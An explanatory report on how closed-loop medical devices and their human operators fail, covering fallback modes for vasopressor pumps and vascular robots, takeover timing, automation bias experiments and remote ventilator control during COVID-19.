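The device must first detect the fault. The guidance recommends checking the sensor's signal quality and, for some devices, monitoring sensor and pump performance. A device with a spare sensor may be able to switch to it and keep working.

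Sometimes nothing is broken but the treatment isn't working. For example, a pump may have been running at its maximum rate for longer than expected with the pressure still below target. The guidance recommends telling the user when this happens. *Closed-Loop Control for Fluid Resuscitation* (Gholami, Haddad and colleagues, 2021) similarly recommends that systems giving fluids into a vein alert the clinician to take over if the patient doesn't respond as expected, much as an autopilot alerts a pilot. An alert doesn't settle what the pump should do until the clinician arrives.

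The next step is to change modes. In the guidance's example, a device delivering a drug under closed-loop control encounters a problem it cannot resolve, such as a disconnected sensor. It notifies the user and switches to an open-loop mode, in which it continues to deliver the drug at a predetermined level without using measurements to adjust the dose.

The example doesn't specify what that level should be. The device could hold the last dose given before it detected the fault, but the fault may already have distorted that dose. If a clot gradually blocks the arterial line and the pressure reading falls, the controller will keep raising the norepinephrine until the device detects the problem. Holding the last dose would then keep the norepinephrine too high. A typical dose from the previous 10 or 15 minutes is probably better. A clinician could also enter a backup rate at the start, though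 that rate will become outdated as the patient's condition changes.

Holding the last *reading* is worse than holding the last dose. *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems* (Felippe, Dias and colleagues, 2026), a review of systems that raise blood pressure automatically, reports that holding the last reading may be acceptable for very short gaps but becomes hazardous over long ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the reading freezes at 60 mmHg, the target is 65, and the controller's integral term raises the infusion rate by 0.1 micrograms a minute, every minute, for each mmHg of shortfall. After ten minutes, the pump is delivering 5 micrograms a minute more than before, based on a reading that is ten minutes old.

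Meanwhile, the device should give the user enough information to intervene. The FDA recommends that it show why the mode changed, which mode it is now in, how much drug it gave under automatic control, the patient's vital-sign history, and how to resolve the problem. If an alarm read only "sensor fault", a nurse from another ward would have to work out the rest.

Limits on delivery matter more when the device is not using measurements to correct the dose. The guidance suggests considering upper and lower limits on the rate, a limit on how fast the rate can change, and a limit on the total amount of drug given, including any the body has not yet responded to. For norepinephrine, the lower limit may be as important as the upper one, because a pump whose rate drifts towards zero is almost as dangerous as one that stops.

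Before automatic control resumes, the device should have enough information about the patient again, and the user, if there is one, should have entered any treatment given by hand. If a loose plug makes contact again after three minutes and nobody has come, the device could stay at the preset dose or start controlling the pressure again. There is less reason to require a person to restart automatic control here, because nobody has given other drugs in the meantime and waiting would mean going on without feedback. A reasonable compromise might be to resume automatically after a period of clean signal, with tighter dose limits, and keep the alarm on until somebody checks the patient. The device should not switch back and forth if the plug keeps losing contact.

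Afterwards, staff need to be able to reconstruct what happened. The final draft of the standard's 2020 amendment (IEC, 2020) requires a way to log at least the target, the controller's output, the variable it controls and any other patient measurement it uses. The FDA also suggests logging mode changes and how many times clinicians intervened. With such a log, an investigator can tell whether the device entered fallback mode before or after the patient deteriorated.

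If a fallback relies on a person, the guidance also recommends designing it around that person's reaction time, training and access to the controls. Manufacturers should then verify that users can do what the fallback requires.

### The time budget for a takeover

For a takeover to prevent harm without help from the fallback,

detection + alert + arrival + understanding + action < time to harm

The device needs time to recognise the fault, and more time passes before someone notices the alarm and reaches the patient or the controls. That person must then understand what has gone wrong and act. If all of this takes longer than the fault would take to harm the patient, the fallback must keep the patient safe for the extra time.

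Detection alone can take up much of the available time. An arterial line measures blood pressure with every heartbeat, but an arm cuff may inflate only once every one to five minutes. Felippe and colleagues recommend notifying the clinician when two consecutive cuff measurements are unavailable. On a five-minute cycle, that alert could come ten minutes after the last good reading.

In a hypothetical case, a patient on norepinephrine has a mean arterial pressure of 65 mmHg, which would be 40 without the drug, when the arterial sensor fails. The device takes 30 seconds to detect the failure, and until then the pump keeps running as before. A nurse notices the alarm 15 seconds later, takes two minutes to arrive, one minute to understand the problem and 30 seconds to change the infusion, which is 4.25 minutes after the sensor failed. Felippe and colleagues put the typical manual response to low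 blood pressure at more than two minutes.

If the pump's fallback is to stop, and the drug's effect halves every 2.4 minutes, then t minutes after the pump stops

pressure = 40 + 25 × 0.5^(t/2.4)

The pressure reaches 50 mmHg about 3.2 minutes after the pump stops, or 3.7 minutes after the sensor fails. If harm begins at 50 mmHg, the nurse is about half a minute too late.

The nurse is later than that, because restarting the infusion does not restore the pressure at once. Felippe and colleagues say an adjustment to a norepinephrine infusion takes three to five minutes to work. The takeover isn't complete until the treatment works, so even with the shortest delay it needs 7.25 minutes. A syringe dose of phenylephrine acts in one to three minutes and could shorten this if someone with the authority to give it is there.

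If the pump continues at a preset dose, the result depends on the patient. The last two rows of the table are for a patient who is getting worse, with pressure falling by 2 mmHg a minute.

| After the sensor fails | Pressure reaches 50 mmHg | Takeover takes effect | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump stops | After 3.7 minutes | After 7.25 minutes | 3.6 minutes too late |
| Preset dose, stable patient | Never | After 7.25 minutes | No limit |
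| Preset dose, patient getting worse | After 7.5 minutes | After 7.25 minutes | 0.25 minutes |
| The same, but the nurse arrives two minutes later | After 7.5 minutes | After 9.25 minutes | 1.75 minutes too late |

Only the half-life and the drug's delay come from published figures, and treating the pressure as proportional to the remaining drug is a simplification. But the example shows why a preset dose is much better than stopping, and why it isn't enough for every patient. A stable patient could stay on it for a long time but a bleeding patient could not, and the device can't distinguish between them because it has just lost the sensor it needs to do so.

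The safety of a fallback depends partly on staffing. The same pump with the same settings could be safe on an ordinary night and unsafe during a surge, when the nurse takes two minutes longer to arrive. A hospital should therefore check the time the fallback allows for someone to respond against the slowest response it can plausibly expect, since an average can hide delays long enough to make the fallback unsafe.

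The time available for someone to take over is very different for other devices. No one can reach a patient within the ten seconds or so that a failed pacemaker may allow, so the fallback has to work without human help. A wearer whose insulin pump stops has hours, so a loud enough alarm may be sufficient. In robotic surgery, the surgeon may already be at the controls but still needs time to understand the problem and act, and a cut may be over in seconds.

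### Faults that may not trigger the fallback

A fallback can begin only after the device detects a fault. In a narrative review, Felippe and colleagues divide the failures of closed-loop blood pressure systems into problems with sensors, algorithms and the connections between components. They say that studies report failures much less often than successes, so there is no good estimate of how often each kind occurs.

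Sensor failures range from obvious to almost invisible. In an early system for caesarean sections, which used an arm cuff, monitoring failures interrupted automatic control in 7 of 60 patients, mostly because of shivering. Total loss of signal is easy to detect, but drift is harder because the readings continue and look plausible. For example, if the arterial sensor slips 20 cm below the heart, the controller may hold the displayed pressure at 65 while the true pressure is about 50, without triggering the fallback.

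Finger cuffs estimate blood pressure continuously without a needle in an artery, but their signal deteriorates when the small vessels in the hand constrict. Norepinephrine works by constricting vessels, so the readings may become less reliable as a patient gets worse and needs more of the drug, which is when the controller most depends on them. A second sensor of a different kind helps, and Felippe and colleagues suggest an arm cuff as a backup, with a supervisory check if the two disagree by more than a set amount.

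Algorithms can also make a poor signal worse. The review's best example comes from two systems that treated low blood pressure during caesarean sections with the drugs phenylephrine and ephedrine. The original, DIVA, chose the drug based on blood pressure and heart rate. Its successor, ADIVA, also adjusted the speed of each dose according to whether the pressure was rising or falling. ADIVA's median error was 13.1% of the target, against 9.5% for DIVA, and its control was less steady. Felippe and colleagues think ADIVA was reacting to noise in the finger-cuff readings as if the patient's condition were changing.

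If a simple controller copes better with a poor signal, a device could switch from full automatic control to a slower, more cautious controller before resorting to a fixed dose. Felippe and colleagues recommend this switch when the signal quality or delay passes a set threshold. It would keep some feedback control for the patient while a nurse is on the way. However, staff would have to recognise another mode, and a nurse who believes the pump is at a fixed dose may be surprised when the dose changes.

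Other algorithm failures are more familiar to engineers. An on–off controller may switch back and forth when the pressure hovers around the target. The controller's running sum can grow too large while the pump is at its maximum rate, just as it can during manual control. Delays can make the dose oscillate, because each correction responds to a pressure that has already changed. The delay between a change in pressure and the effect of the treatment can be 10 to 30 seconds with an arterial line and two to four minutes with an arm cuff. A controller that was stable in testing may therefore become unstable when a hospital connects it to a slower monitor.

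The link between monitor, controller and pump can fail. Two of the studies in the review documented communication failures that delayed or prevented dose changes. When the link breaks, the pump may keep following an old command. One remedy is a watchdog, a timer that the controller must keep resetting with regular messages. If the messages stop, the pump switches to its preset rate and sounds an alarm. The preset has to be stored in the pump, because a controller that has crashed or lost its connection can't send it.

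These failures can also combine. A noisy sensor may cause frequent dose changes, which overload a weak connection, while repeated alarms make staff slower to respond. Testing each component separately would probably miss such a sequence. The introduction to IEC 60601-1-10 (Slovenian standards institute edition, SIST, 2008) states that classical software validation may not ensure acceptable risk under all clinical conditions.

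### When the fallback is to withdraw

Some robots can retreat easily. One that moves an ultrasound probe over the skin, for example, can usually lift it off without doing harm. Before doing that, the robot in *EmbodiedUS-FS* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries to recover with small local adjustments. If these keep failing, it makes a new plan or asks a person to confirm what to do. Asking is a reasonable fallback for an ultrasound scan because the patient can safely wait for an answer.

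What counts as safe is much less clear inside a blood vessel. In *Autonomous Robotic Navigation for Endovascular Brain-Computer Interface Access*, Robertshaw, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained software to steer a guidewire and catheter from a vein in the neck into the large vein that runs over the top of the brain. Doctors already use this route to place an implant that records brain signals. The team divided the route into two parts and tested the software on each part in two anatomies, one of which was not used in training.

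The researchers also trained a separate detector to estimate the probability that the attempt would fail within the next 20 control steps, or a little under three seconds in simulation. The detector displayed a warning at 50%. If the estimate stayed above 80% for six steps in a row, the robot could automatically pull the guidewire back for ten steps.

In 1,000 simulated attempts, the detector worked very well. It gave a warning before 99.3% to 100% of the failures, depending on the route and anatomy, with a median of 2.9 to 3.6 seconds to spare. It raised false alarms in only 0.8% to 6.7% of the successful attempts. (One of the 100% figures rests on just four failures.)

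The physical tests used rigid plastic models of the veins under X-ray imaging, and 14 of 20 runs succeeded. The estimated risk rose before the failures, but it also rose in runs that were going well. In successful runs on the first part of the route, the average estimate was above the 50% warning level for much of the later portion. In a patient, a detector like this could pull back a wire that was about to reach its target.

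Robertshaw and colleagues suggest that the motion, timing or image-derived positions differed between the simulation and the physical setup. Timing seems a plausible cause. The detector's inputs included how far through the attempt the robot was, and simulated attempts ended after about 60 seconds. If many of the simulated failures were attempts that ran out of time, elapsed time would have been a strong predictor of failure. Successful physical runs averaged 85 to 188 seconds, compared with 10 to 13 in simulation, so elapsed time could have been misleading in the physical setup.

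Even perfect prediction of failures would not show that withdrawal is a safe response to them. The team did not run matched tests with the withdrawal response switched off, so whether it helped is unknown. They note that withdrawal could prolong the procedure, rub the wire repeatedly against the vessel wall, or interrupt an attempt that would have recovered by itself.

The study also measured success by whether the wire reached its target, not by the force on the vessel, so a wire counted as a success may have torn the vessel wall on the way, and one that stopped short may have done no damage. In the unfamiliar anatomy, all the physical failures involved substantial friction, and several wires became lodged. Pulling back automatically is a bad response in that situation, because a wire that is stuck going forward may also catch coming back. Holding still and calling the operator might be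 safer, at least when the operator is in the room.

Robertshaw and colleagues describe the withdrawal as a proof of concept and recommend that, for now, an operator switch it on and supervise it. They propose comparing an operator alone, an operator with warnings, and automatic withdrawal. To decide between them, a trial would need to measure force and injury as well as whether the device reaches its target, in models that stretch and move like real veins.

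## Control at the bedside and how it fails

Most devices that cannot handle a fault alone rely on a person in the room to deal with it. There are good reasons to trust that person over anyone further away, but only if they can reach the device, see what is wrong and treat the patient by hand.

### The case for the person at the bed

Suppose a surgeon operating in the abdomen leans on the large vein that carries blood from the legs back to the heart. Less blood reaches the heart, the blood pressure drops, and a closed-loop pump responds with more norepinephrine. An anaesthetist at the table sees the cause and asks the surgeon to move their hand. The pressure recovers without a further dose, and the anaesthetist expects it to overshoot because the dose the pump just added is still acting.

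Someone watching only the monitor data would miss much of what matters in an emergency, because sensors don't detect things like grey skin, a wet sheet under a disconnected line, or a colleague injecting another drug. The person at the bedside can see these things, and can press a button or clamp a tube even when the network is down. They are also usually the quickest to act.

It is hard to dispute that whoever is with the patient should have the final say over stopping or suspending the device. The example seems to support giving that person the final say over its other actions too, but it involves an attentive anaesthetist who has been in the room since the operation began. On a ward at night, the nearest person may be a nurse who has several other patients and last looked at this one 40 minutes ago.

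### Getting to the bed

During an infectious disease outbreak, a nurse standing three metres from the pump, behind a glass door, may need several minutes to reach it because of the protective clothing required. *Emergency Use Guidance for Remote Control of Medical Devices* (2020), a consensus report (CR511) from AAMI, an American medical technology association, cites a study in which staff took 7 minutes to put on protective clothing and 10 minutes to take it off. With some equipment, it can take more than 15 minutes. In the earlier example of a deteriorating patient on norepinephrine, the patient's blood pressure became dangerous 7.5 minutes after the sensor failed, so putting on protective clothing alone would take nearly all of that time.

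If a nurse in one isolation room hears an alarm from another and needs a complete change of protective gear, taking off the used set and putting on a new one takes 17 minutes. Wards that group patients with the same infection can avoid much of this delay because staff can move between beds in the same gown. Some staff would also enter quickly, only partly protected, to save a life, at some risk to themselves.

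The claim that bedside staff know the patient best is also weaker when the patient is in isolation. AAMI cites studies in which isolated patients received fewer staff visits and suffered more adverse events. It proposes letting staff adjust devices from outside the room.

Understaffing causes delays that are harder to see. Suppose that 15% of the time, each patient needs care that a nurse cannot interrupt, such as clearing an airway. When a device raises an alarm, the chance that the nurse cannot leave another patient is 15% if the nurse has one other patient and 60% if the nurse has four others.

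That calculation assumes that alarms come one at a time, which may not be true in a hospital-wide emergency. If a fault in a shared monitoring system cuts off the blood pressure readings for all five patients, all five pumps go into fallback mode at once. If each takeover takes a minute and a half, the fifth patient waits six minutes for the nurse to start, plus the time spent walking between beds. Bedside control does not need a network, but a network failure can still create more work than the bedside staff can do.

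The person who reaches the bedside may also not know the machine. In a surge, hospitals borrow staff from other wards and use whatever equipment is available. During the COVID-19 pandemic, some used anaesthesia machines as intensive care ventilators, and AAMI describes modifications for doing so. An anaesthesia machine can recirculate the patient's breath through a canister that absorbs carbon dioxide, and the absorbent eventually runs out. An ordinary intensive care ventilator has no such canister, so an experienced nurse might not think to check the absorbent when a patient's carbon dioxide rises.

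### What the person at the bed can see

Even someone at the bedside can miss internal bleeding when a closed-loop device keeps the patient's blood pressure steady. With an ordinary pump, a low-pressure alarm and the need to keep raising the infusion rate would warn the nurse. According to the FDA guidance, a closed-loop device can remove both warnings.

Even modest automation might have a similar effect. An anaesthetist who writes down vital signs by hand has to look at them every few minutes, and a system that records them automatically removes that prompt. Tse, Li and colleagues (2020) note in *Comparison of the Effects of Automated and Manual Record Keeping* that only a few studies had examined how such systems affect anaesthetists' monitoring.

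In some procedures, surgeons cannot directly see where their instruments are. Sinus surgeons, for example, may rely on a navigation system while working close to the brain and the carotid arteries. The Week's *AI surgical tools might be injuring patients* summarises a Reuters investigation of one such system, TruDi, which uses machine learning. The FDA had received at least 100 unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and adverse events, many alleging that the software had misinformed surgeons about the position of instruments inside patients' heads. These reports do not establish what caused the injuries. If the allegations are right, though, the surgeon's presence offered little protection, because the surgeon depended on the faulty software to locate the instrument.

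### Being ready to take over

The FDA guidance lists four problems that can leave a user unready to intervene: complacency, automation bias, loss of situational awareness and skill degradation. They disrupt a user's attempt to take over at different points. For example, a nurse may have used the same closed-loop norepinephrine system for a year without a serious fault.

- Complacency means watching a system less often or less closely because it seems unlikely to be wrong. The nurse now checks the pump once an hour instead of every ten minutes, so a slipped sensor can go unnoticed for longer.
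- With automation bias, the nurse believes the device without checking. The screen shows a pressure of 65 mmHg while the patient is grey and drowsy, and the nurse trusts the screen. The takeover never begins.
- Loss of situational awareness means no longer knowing the state of the patient or the device. When an alarm does sound, the nurse doesn't know what the dose was or which way it was moving, and has to work this out while the pressure falls.
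- Skill degradation affects the last step. The nurse has not adjusted norepinephrine by hand for months, forgets how long a change takes to work, and raises the rate again too soon.

A nurse may have one of these problems without the others. A nurse who watches closely and correctly diagnoses a fault can still set the wrong dose, and one who is expert at manual control will not step in if they never doubt what the screen shows.

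According to *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis*, people who take back control after relying on automation may be unprepared and have weakened skills. Overload, complexity and fatigue, which are all common in a surge, make this worse.

Skill loss probably affects new staff differently from experienced staff. A nurse who ran such infusions by hand for ten years can lose the skill but may regain it quickly with practice. One who trained after the hospital bought the closed-loop system may never have learned it. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* raises a similar concern about trainee surgeons, who may complete an operation with continuous prompting but not form a lasting understanding of the anatomy, the order of steps or what to do when something fails. The review proposes testing whether trainees still perform well after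 the guidance is removed. This test would also suit closed-loop devices, because staff lose the device's help when they take over.

Alarm fatigue, in which people respond less to alarms after hearing many that didn't matter, delays the start of a takeover. Suppose a nurse looks after five pumps for a 12-hour shift, and each pump gives a false alarm every 10 hours and has a real fault every 500 hours. The nurse hears about six false alarms a shift and meets a real fault about once every eight shifts, so there are 50 false alarms for each real one. This nurse could reasonably finish the task in hand before going to look. But in the earlier norepinephrine example, a two-minute delay made the takeover too late for a deteriorating patient. Making the alarm less sensitive would reduce the false alarms, but the device would detect some real faults later.

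### Experiments on automation bias

*The surgeon in the loop* (STITCHES, November 2026), a surgical newsletter item, summarised an experiment that Morais and colleagues published in *Surgical Endoscopy*. Nineteen surgeons looked at 20 still frames from robotic gallbladder operations. Some frames carried a mock-up overlay, presented as the work of an AI system, that suggested where to cut. The surgeons accepted 43 of 71 wrong suggestions (60.6%) and 76.9% of the right ones. Their overall accuracy was 65.4%.

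Those percentages are enough to reconstruct the rest, assuming that accuracy means accepting right suggestions and rejecting wrong ones.

| | Surgeons accepted | Surgeons rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Right suggestion (about 160) | About 123 | About 37 |
| Wrong suggestion (71) | 43 | 28 |

On these figures, a surgeon who accepted every suggestion would have been right about 69% of the time, slightly more often than the surgeons who used their judgement. Those surgeons rejected 28 wrong suggestions but also 37 right ones. Their review may still have been worthwhile, because cutting in the wrong place can do much more harm than ignoring good advice.

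The experiment has some limits. A surgeon in a real operation can move the camera, pull on the tissue and wait for a better view. About 31% of the suggestions were wrong, presumably far more than a hospital would tolerate in a product. Accepting a wrong suggestion also doesn't prove that it changed the surgeon's mind, since some surgeons might have chosen the same wrong place unaided.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which the effect was larger. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

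| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even very experienced readers were wrong in more than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong. The comparison is between good and bad suggestions, so part of the gap may exist because good suggestions helped readers, not because bad ones misled them.

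Other studies report much smaller numbers. Aubreville (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, describes an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, once alone and once with AI support. The support improved their overall performance. The rate of automation bias was 7%, counting only cases in which wrong advice overturned a judgement the expert had previously got right. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a study in which clinicians abandoned a correct decision for a computerised diagnostic system's wrong advice in 6% of cases.

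These figures don't necessarily conflict with the 61% in the surgeons' experiment. If a system is wrong in 10% of cases and people follow it in 60% of those, they follow it into error in only 6% of all cases. The rate across all cases helps determine whether a system does more good than harm overall. The rate among cases where the system is wrong matters more for override authority, because it measures how often people follow the device when they should override it.

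Aubreville reports that time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent among the pathologists but seemed to make the resulting errors worse. The pathologists also relied more on the AI's estimate when they were hurried. This is a reason for concern about emergencies, although estimating cell percentages under time pressure is very different from responding to a failing infusion.

Deliberately false information may be even harder to resist. In *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, Hudes describes a 2026 study that gave 225 physicians written neurological intensive care cases with AI advice. Physicians made a harmful decision 49.4% of the time when the researchers had steered the advice towards a harmful choice, and 2.0% of the time when they had not. Only two physicians detected the manipulation. A cyberattack that altered a device's readings could plausibly fool bedside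 staff in the same way, although they could examine the patient, which the physicians in the study could not do.

All these experiments tested software that gives advice, and it isn't clear how well the results apply to devices that act. People have to act to follow advice, whereas a closed-loop pump carries on unless someone intervenes. This suggests that people would let more of the pump's errors through. But those errors unfold over minutes, and staff can examine the patient and repeat measurements, so they have more than one chance to notice.

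### Overriding a device that was right

A person can take over from a device that was doing the right thing, although warnings about automation bias tend to imply that staff should intervene more. Agler lists rejection of automation alongside automation bias among the risks of autonomous devices, because users who distrust a device may lose its benefits.

The two errors pull against each other, and the balance depends on what each would cost. A takeover is worthwhile when

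p × H > (1 − p) × C

Here p is the chance that the device is wrong, H is the harm a takeover would prevent if the device is wrong, and C is the harm a needless takeover would do. If H is ten times C, the nurse should take over if p is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. If H and C are equal, the nurse should take over only if the device is more likely wrong than right.

Taking manual control of a blood pressure pump on a quiet night has little downside. The nurse sets the rate by hand for a few minutes, checks the sensor and the patient, and restarts automatic control, so it makes sense to act on a modest suspicion that something is wrong. During a surge of patients, such as after a train crash, a nurse who is adjusting one pump by hand cannot attend to other patients. The same suspicion might then not justify a takeover unless the nurse can hand those patients to someone else.

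Trials suggest that a needless takeover usually makes control worse. *Anesthesia Management via an Automated Control System for Propofol, Remifentanil, and Rocuronium* describes a system that controls sedation, pain relief and muscle relaxation together. It was no worse than anaesthesiologists on all three, within the trial's margin, and kept all three in range about 87% of the time. In the pooled blood pressure trials by Alvarado-Sánchez and colleagues, closed-loop control did considerably better than people. But such trials include few emergencies, when an experienced nurse is most likely to want to override the device.

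It is also unclear which error is more common. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* summarises a study by Leon and colleagues in which surgeons judged five language models' answers to 15 complex cardiac surgery scenarios. The surgeons then saw expert answers and could revise their judgements. They changed 7.57% of all ratings from approval to disapproval and 2.59% from disapproval to approval, and the researchers concluded that the main problem was accepting plausible but wrong reasoning.

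That comparison depends on how many of the initial ratings were approvals. If three-quarters were, the surgeons reversed about 10% of their approvals and the same share of their disapprovals, which would be no imbalance. The gallbladder experiment is better evidence that people err towards acceptance, because the surgeons accepted 61% of wrong suggestions and rejected 23% of right ones.

At the bedside, the same sign can lead a nurse to trust a pump too much or too little. Suppose the pump has doubled the norepinephrine dose in half an hour while the displayed pressure has stayed at its target. A clot may be blocking the arterial line and making the reading too low, in which case a nurse who always trusts the pump will leave the patient on too much drug. But the patient may instead be bleeding, and a nurse who readily distrusts the pump might cut the dose, which could be disastrous.

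An independent measurement, such as an arm cuff reading, takes about a minute and will often show whether the line is faulty or the patient's blood pressure is really low, though cuffs are less reliable at very low pressures. If the cuff shows a much higher pressure than the line, the line is probably at fault. If they agree, the pump is responding to a real problem, and the patient needs a doctor, and perhaps blood, rather than less norepinephrine. Taking a second measurement is more useful than telling staff to trust the pump more or less.

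### Can hospitals make takeovers better?

Researchers have paid much more attention to how well closed-loop devices control treatment than to how people take over from them. *Prediction of surgery start for automated anesthesia using draping detection* notes that work on closed-loop anaesthesia has paid minimal attention to the transitions between automatic and other modes. It proposes automating more of these transitions by detecting from video when staff drape the patient and using that to predict when surgery will start. This could reduce routine manual switching, but it would not help with an unexpected fault and would give anaesthetists even less practice at changing modes.

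If a device's instructions rely on the user to recognise a new danger and intervene, the FDA expects the manufacturer to supply test results showing that this is an adequate safeguard. This rules out the common practice of assuming, without testing, that the clinician will notice the problem.

Testing this properly is difficult because volunteers in a simulation expect something to go wrong, so they watch more closely than a nurse who has used the same pump for months without incident. The FDA recognises that automation-related errors may be unpredictable in simulated use, and suggests that some testing may have to happen in a clinical setting. It also recommends that clinical studies collect data on how users respond when a fault puts the device into fallback mode. Such faults are not necessarily rare. The monitoring failures in the caesarean study mentioned earlier, for example, were chances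 to time a takeover and see whether it went well.

Training drills are the most obvious remedy. The FDA suggests that trainees may need to experience complacency, automation bias, failed alarms and rare critical events in practice sessions to learn how to recover from them. The guidance cites no trial showing that this improves real takeovers. Two studies offer indirect support. In the mammogram experiment, very experienced readers resisted wrong suggestions much better than novices, and Aubreville found that more experienced pathologists depended less on the AI. But these findings concern years of practice rather than short drills, and even experienced radiologists did not avoid the problem entirely.

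The design of a drill probably matters a lot. If the device is faulty in every exercise, trainees can score full marks by always overriding it, and may take that habit back to the ward. A better drill would include false alarms and unusual doses that are correct. It should also include faults that trigger no alarm, so that trainees practise noticing problems themselves. Some drills could take place without notice on a night shift, using a simulated patient in a spare room, to measure how long real staff take to arrive.

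Clearer displays could help with clinicians' loss of awareness. The FDA recommends showing past doses as well as the present one. For the bleeding patient, a graph of the dose over the last hour would quickly reveal the bleeding, even while the pressure stays steady. There is good reason to expect this to work, but the manufacturer has to test it for each device, because a graph that is clear to its designers may be unclear to a nurse from another ward.

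Displays can also mislead. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* lists several possible defences against automation bias, including showing users the uncertainty in an AI's output, explaining the system's reasoning, stressing human accountability and teaching users when the system is reliable. However, the cardiac training review warns that a probability displayed to two decimal places may look more certain than the data justify. A nurse deciding whether to trust a blood pressure reading would probably find "signal poor, check with cuff" more useful than "confidence 71.43%".

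Stressing accountability looks like the least useful item on that list in an emergency. It might make staff check more carefully when they have time, but it doesn't help a nurse who is putting on a gown or standing at another bed. It could also encourage defensive overrides by staff who would rather answer for their own decision than for the machine's.

The FDA recommends providing handover information when automatic control ends, such as the reason for the change and the dose so far. This should help a newly arrived nurse work out what has happened more quickly, although too much text could slow the nurse down. A fairly inexpensive test would be to compare takeovers with and without the information, using the same simulated fault. Hospitals could also do something similar at shift changes, with the outgoing nurse stating the device's mode, target, recent dose trend and fallback while both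 nurses look at the screen.

To prevent skill loss, a hospital could ask staff to run some infusions by hand regularly. That would maintain the skill in the people most likely to need it and make them look at the patient more often. However, some patients would get less steady control so that others might be safer later, which is hard to justify when a patient is unstable. Practising by hand on stable patients and simulating harder cases would avoid most of that problem, but staff would then get the least practice with the patients whose infusions they are most likely to have to take over.

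## Control from a central station and how it fails

Someone elsewhere may be able to help when nobody can reach the bed in time or when the person who gets there has never used the machine. Central control can mean a therapist watching ventilator readings in another building or a server that can change every pump in the hospital.

### What a hospital can centralise

| What the centre can do | Example | Who or what carries it out | What a central fault can do |
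|---|---|---|---|
| View | A therapist watches ventilators on several wards | Bedside staff | Leave a deteriorating patient unnoticed |
| Advise or give orders | A remote doctor asks a nurse to raise the oxygen | Bedside staff | Delay help, or base it on wrong data |
| Change one device's settings | A remote doctor changes a ventilator's mode | The device | Harm one patient |
| Command a whole fleet | A server sends new dose limits to every pump | All the devices | Harm many patients at once |

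When a central station is used only for monitoring or advice, a nurse can question a strange instruction before it affects the patient. That check is lost if the station controls the device directly, unless the designers replace it with another.

Hospitals already use one kind of central command, the drug library update for infusion pumps. A pharmacist edits the library on a server and the pumps download it over the network, so a mistaken limit can spread to all of them. Central commands that directly change treatment for many patients at once still seem hypothetical.

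### The case for central control

The main argument for control from a central station is that experts are scarce. Goldman's 2023 talk, *Remote control of Medical Devices – Are we ready?*, points out that places without intensive care beds lack clinicians who know how to use ventilators, so delivering the machines in a disaster is not enough. A specialist at a central station could help several such places in one night.

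Central control can also save the time staff spend getting to the patient. In the earlier example of a deteriorating patient on norepinephrine, the nurse's takeover took effect after 7.25 minutes, with 15 seconds to spare. A remote operator who responded as quickly as the nurse but did not have to travel would need 5.25 minutes, and would not have to put on protective clothing first.

The fault in that example, though, was a failed blood pressure sensor, so the remote operator would have no reading either. Unless the patient was already wearing an arm cuff that the operator could trigger, someone would still have to go in.

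The argument for fleet commands is that a central station can detect a pattern that staff on a single ward would miss. Suppose a software fault makes each pump misbehave once in 1,000 days on average. Staff on a ward with ten pumps would see it about every 100 days and might blame the nurse or the sensor. A station supervising 400 pumps would detect a case every two or three days. Once the fault was found, the station could act on all 400 pumps within seconds, whereas a technician spending three minutes on each would take 20 hours.

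Sending "stop" to every pump would be dangerous, however, because some would be delivering norepinephrine. It would be safer to command each pump to enter its own fallback mode and call a nurse. Even then, 400 simultaneous alarms could be worse than the original fault, so the station should probably send the command in batches small enough for the staff to handle.

### Remote ventilators during COVID-19

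Early in the pandemic, many hospitals moved infusion pumps into the corridor and, where the design allowed, ran the ventilator's control panel out of the room on a cable. The NKV-550, a ventilator from the Japanese company Nihon Kohden, had a second screen for this purpose on a ten-metre cable. It could do everything except switch the machine on or off, and the operator could usually still see the patient.

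Other systems used the hospital network. A temporary FDA policy in 2020 let manufacturers add remote adjustment to ventilators without the usual new submission, and Medtronic did so for its PB980. Zhang (2024), an engineer at Massachusetts General Hospital, explains in *Safety Considerations of Medical Device Remote Control in the Tele-Critical Care Context* that the software copied the ventilator's screen to a distant computer and sent the user's clicks back as positions on that screen.

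*Rapid Implementation of Remote Ventilator Monitoring and Control During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Bruen, 2021) describes installing this system on 40 ventilators. It took ten days from the first idea and cost about $1,200 per ventilator. Doctors and respiratory therapists made four or five fewer visits to each patient a day, about half as many as before. Bruen reported no complications or adverse events from remote operation. This is reassuring about common problems, but a study of 40 ventilators with no comparison group provides little evidence about rare ones.

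Another hospital used remote control for 17 patients between January and April 2021, for a median of ten days. *Novel Technology Deployed for Remote Ventilator Management by Respiratory Therapists* (2022) concludes that the approach was feasible but the system needed to be easier to set up and use. Vagvolgyi, Khrenov and colleagues at Johns Hopkins built a robot that operated the ventilator's touchscreen while the clinician stayed outside the room (*Telerobotic Operation of Intensive Care Unit Ventilators*, 2021).

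### The Army-backed network

The US Army's telemedicine research centre backed a more ambitious project, the National Emergency Tele-Critical Care Network. Remote specialists used secure mobile applications to support local clinicians, mostly with advice as defined in the table above. By September 2023, according to Goldman, three teams had supported 34 hospitals in 14 states or territories and provided almost 5,000 patient days of care.

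A follow-on programme set out to add control of the devices. In one of its systems, the NKV-550 ventilator plugs into a bedside computer made by DocBox. That computer exchanges data with a cloud server, and a specialist anywhere can use a web page to see the ventilator's readings and change its settings.

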